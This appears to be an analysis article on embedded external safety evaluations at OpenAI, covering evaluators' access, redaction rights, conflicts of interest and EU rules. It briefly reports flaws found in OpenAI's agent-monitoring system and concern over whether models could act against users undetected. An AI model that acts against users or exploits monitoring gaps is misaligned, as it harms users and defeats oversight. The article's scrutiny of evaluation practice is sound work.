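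Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, objects that employees tell evaluators what they are missing. She adds that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Head Topics' repost of an NPR report.

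Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. thezvi agrees that OpenAI hasn't met Altman's promise, though he welcomes the pilots as a first step. He adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which he considers an embedded evaluator's main job. Transluce's follow-up, planned for early 2027, may come closer to such a check because it would cover how OpenAI uses test results to decide whether to release a model.

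Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by thezvi, recalls watching auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. He says he asked colleagues why these negotiations were necessary after Altman's public commitment, and nobody had a good answer.

### Reasons to limit access

Developers have good reasons to be careful. The weights of a leading model are very expensive to produce, and anyone who stole them could run the model without its safeguards. Evaluators also move between companies, and Reuters reports that AI companies worry that evaluators working on their premises could take secrets to rivals (*External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, carried by The Straits Times).

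Charnock and colleagues argue that embedding evaluators at the developer makes deep access safer, because the developer can apply stronger security controls than it could if they worked elsewhere. METR and Redwood Research each embedded one researcher at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. OpenAI gave the researchers access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. Its employees accompanied them on site, and they worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building.

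METR and Redwood found several weaknesses in the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. OpenAI told them it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this. A public list of unrepaired weaknesses could help an attacker, so a short delay before publication is reasonable. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix findings before evaluators publish them. But a fix doesn't show the public what else the evaluators found. OpenAI received a 61-page report from the July exercise, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI had the right to redact. Under their agreement with OpenAI, METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose what it had removed.

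Time and staff also limit an assessment. For a separate investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, two METR researchers and one from another non-profit were first invited for two days and had six on site in total. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had much worse judgment than human researchers. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) concludes that the study was far from complete. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) Longer visits would help, but the developer's researchers would have to spend more time explaining its systems, and few outsiders have the skills to use the access.

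### Payment and publication

An evaluator who depends on a developer's money or goodwill may hesitate to publish bad news. Transluce isn't accepting payment for its six-week pilot, which was due to start in early December, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a temporary workspace. Working without payment removes one source of pressure, but Transluce still needs OpenAI's permission to return in 2027. OpenAI must also approve each person Transluce sends, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

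Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI sees the report first and can ask for non-public information to be removed. Transluce may say whether the restrictions affected its conclusions, and will list which access requests OpenAI approved or declined. Apollo Research has similar rights, which it calls "meta-transparency" in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). These terms are better than the July terms because readers who learn that OpenAI withheld the evidence for a reassuring conclusion can at least give that conclusion less weight.

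A stricter limit applies to models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce will test at least one, but can't publish any results about it. The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which Transluce describes as independent. The public will learn nothing from this pilot about internal models, which Apollo Research considers a main reason for embedding evaluators. If OpenAI never releases a model, as may happen with GPT-6.1 Astra, the restriction could last indefinitely.

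The Commission's rules for its own experts are stricter about conflicts of interest. When it appoints someone to evaluate a model under Article 92, it must consider shared ownership, staff or resources, and any contracts with that developer or another over at least the previous 12 months. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce all have recent agreements with OpenAI, so the people who know most about examining such models will often have ties to declare, though a contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert. The developer can submit a reasoned objection to an expert, but the Commission makes the appointment.

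The November agreements have so far produced more argument about access than findings. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 4 December 2026) reported Apollo Research's claim that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Researchers at Nightingale warned that the limits might prevent Apollo Research from determining definitively whether models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect it.

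Regulators may eventually set the terms instead. Virkkunen says the AI Act already obliges developers of very capable models to have outside experts test them. In *Call for participants*, a notice of 27 November, the Commission invited proposals for a January 2027 workshop on embedded evaluations. It asked what access evaluators should have, on what grounds and for how long a developer may redact or delay a report, and whether reports should show where material is missing.
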